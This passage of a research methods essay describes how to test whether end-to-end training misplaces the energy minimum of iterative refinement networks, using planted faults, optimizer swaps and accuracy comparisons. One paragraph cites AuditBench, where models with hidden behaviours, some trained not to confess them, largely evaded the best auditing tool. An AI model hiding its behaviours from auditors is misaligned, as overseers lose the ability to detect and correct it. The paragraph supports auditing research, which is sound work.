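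For a refinement network, the planted fault is a minimum in the wrong place. Researchers can plant it by adding a second target to the end-to-end loss, so that the draft is right after ten steps but has moved to a chosen wrong answer after a hundred. In the bowl, a steepness of 1.04 and a minimum at 1.5y\* satisfy both targets almost exactly. In Sudoku, the wrong answer could be the correct grid with every 4 and 7 swapped. Before running tests, the researchers should confirm that the ten-step answer is right and that the slope is zero at the planted wrong answer.

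*AuditBench* also shows why a test needs more than one kind of planted fault. The best tool succeeded up to 86.6% of the time when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage was much smaller when they had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Similarly, a test that finds a minimum planted with one loss might miss a fault that arises naturally.

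The experiment should therefore use more than one planting method. A second method comes from Anil and colleagues, who made networks depend on their starting state by penalizing runs that ended in similar states. The experiment should also vary the size of the fault. If the tests detect a minimum at 1.5y\* but miss one at 1.05y\*, a negative result rules out only large displacements.

The researchers should also develop their tests on one set of planted networks and report sensitivity on another. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for improving their tools, although their published results include behaviours from that group.

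### Retuning without hiding the fault

A new optimizer needs its own settings, so each network should be tuned separately, on data used for neither training nor the final test, with the same number of trials for every version. This may not take much data. When Hertrich and colleagues moved regularizers trained on photographs to CT scans, they readjusted only two numbers, the regularizer's weight and scale, on five images.

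What the tester is allowed to tune affects the result, because tuning the number of steps can hide a misplaced minimum. If a tester doubles the step size in the shaped bowl and then picks the number of steps that gives the best accuracy, they will choose five steps and get an output of 1.03y\*. The draft is passing the right answer at that point, so the results don't show that the minimum is misplaced.

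To avoid this, the tester could choose the step size and momentum by how reliably they lower the energy, without using the right answers, and then run the optimizer until the draft settles. The score from tuning for accuracy is still worth reporting as a second, more lenient measure. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the network works only if someone stops the optimizer at the right time.

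The original optimizer also needs a long run. If it and Newton's method both settle at the same wrong answer, the problem is in the landscape. If the original optimizer stays at the right answer and only Newton's method fails, Newton's method may be unsuitable, or the landscape may have several minima. Restarts help distinguish these two explanations.

### Matching the accuracy before the swap

The versions should be about equally accurate with their original optimizer, because a less accurate network has fewer right answers to lose, and those may come from easier problems.

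Equal accuracy may be hard to reach because local training often performs worse than end-to-end training. In Hertrich and colleagues' denoising experiment, a simple convex regularizer scored 27.94 dB with local training and 28.01 dB with end-to-end training. For one of the largest nonconvex regularizers, the scores were 27.96 and 29.24 dB. Equal accuracy would be easy to reach with a small, constrained network, but such a network might have too little freedom to show the effect.

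A wider network may help. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) compares identical image networks trained either one layer at a time or all together. The performance gap between the two methods narrowed as the layers became wider, and layer-by-layer training did better in the widest four-layer network. These were one-pass networks, so the result may not carry over to refinement steps, but it suggests repeating the comparison at several widths, with all versions the same width each time.

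Stopping end-to-end training early would also equalize the scores, but it could hide the effect. In the bowl, end-to-end training starts with the minimum at y\* and gradually moves it away, so an early copy would show less of this shift than the finished network. Starting both versions from the same locally trained weights, as Hertrich and colleagues did to save computation, could also hide the effect, because the end-to-end version starts near a sound landscape and may stay there.

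The scores also need to match on the measure used in the tests. GLEAM's two networks were within 0.06 dB of each other, but the local network scored 0.922 on structural similarity and the end-to-end network scored 0.893.

### Comparing the drops

The main result is the difference between two drops in accuracy:

(end-to-end accuracy before the swap − after) − (local accuracy before the swap − after)

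The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Version | Original optimizer | New optimizer | Drop | Drop beyond local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 90% | 88% | 2 points | – |
| End-to-end | 92% | 61% | 31 points | 29 points |
| End-to-end, random steps | 91% | 85% | 6 points | 4 points |
| Planted | 91% | 40% | 51 points | 49 points |

With the new optimizer, the local network's accuracy falls by only 2 points, so the new optimizer can solve the puzzles. The end-to-end network's accuracy falls by 29 points more than the local network's. Starting 2 points higher doesn't explain the larger drop, because if the end-to-end network had lost the same share of its right answers as the local network, it would have finished at about 90%. The planted network's large drop shows that the swap can detect a misplaced minimum of that size.

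Researchers should repeat the calculation for each seed. If five seeds give differences of 24, 27, 29, 31 and 34 points, the average is 29 with a standard error of 1.7, so variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gap. If the random-steps version had similar variation, its extra 4-point drop would be too uncertain to interpret without more seeds.

If all four versions lost about 30 points, the new optimizer would probably be the cause. If only the planted version fell, end-to-end training probably didn't cause a fault as large as the planted one, at least on this task. If even the planted version stayed near 91%, the swap would be too weak a test to support any conclusion about the others.

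Testing one architecture wouldn't settle the general question. Hertrich and colleagues kept the optimizer and changed the task, but their results show how much the architecture can matter. When they moved from photographs to CT scans, the advantage of end-to-end training shrank from 1.28 to 0.91 dB for one large regularizer and grew from 1.66 to 2.85 dB for another.
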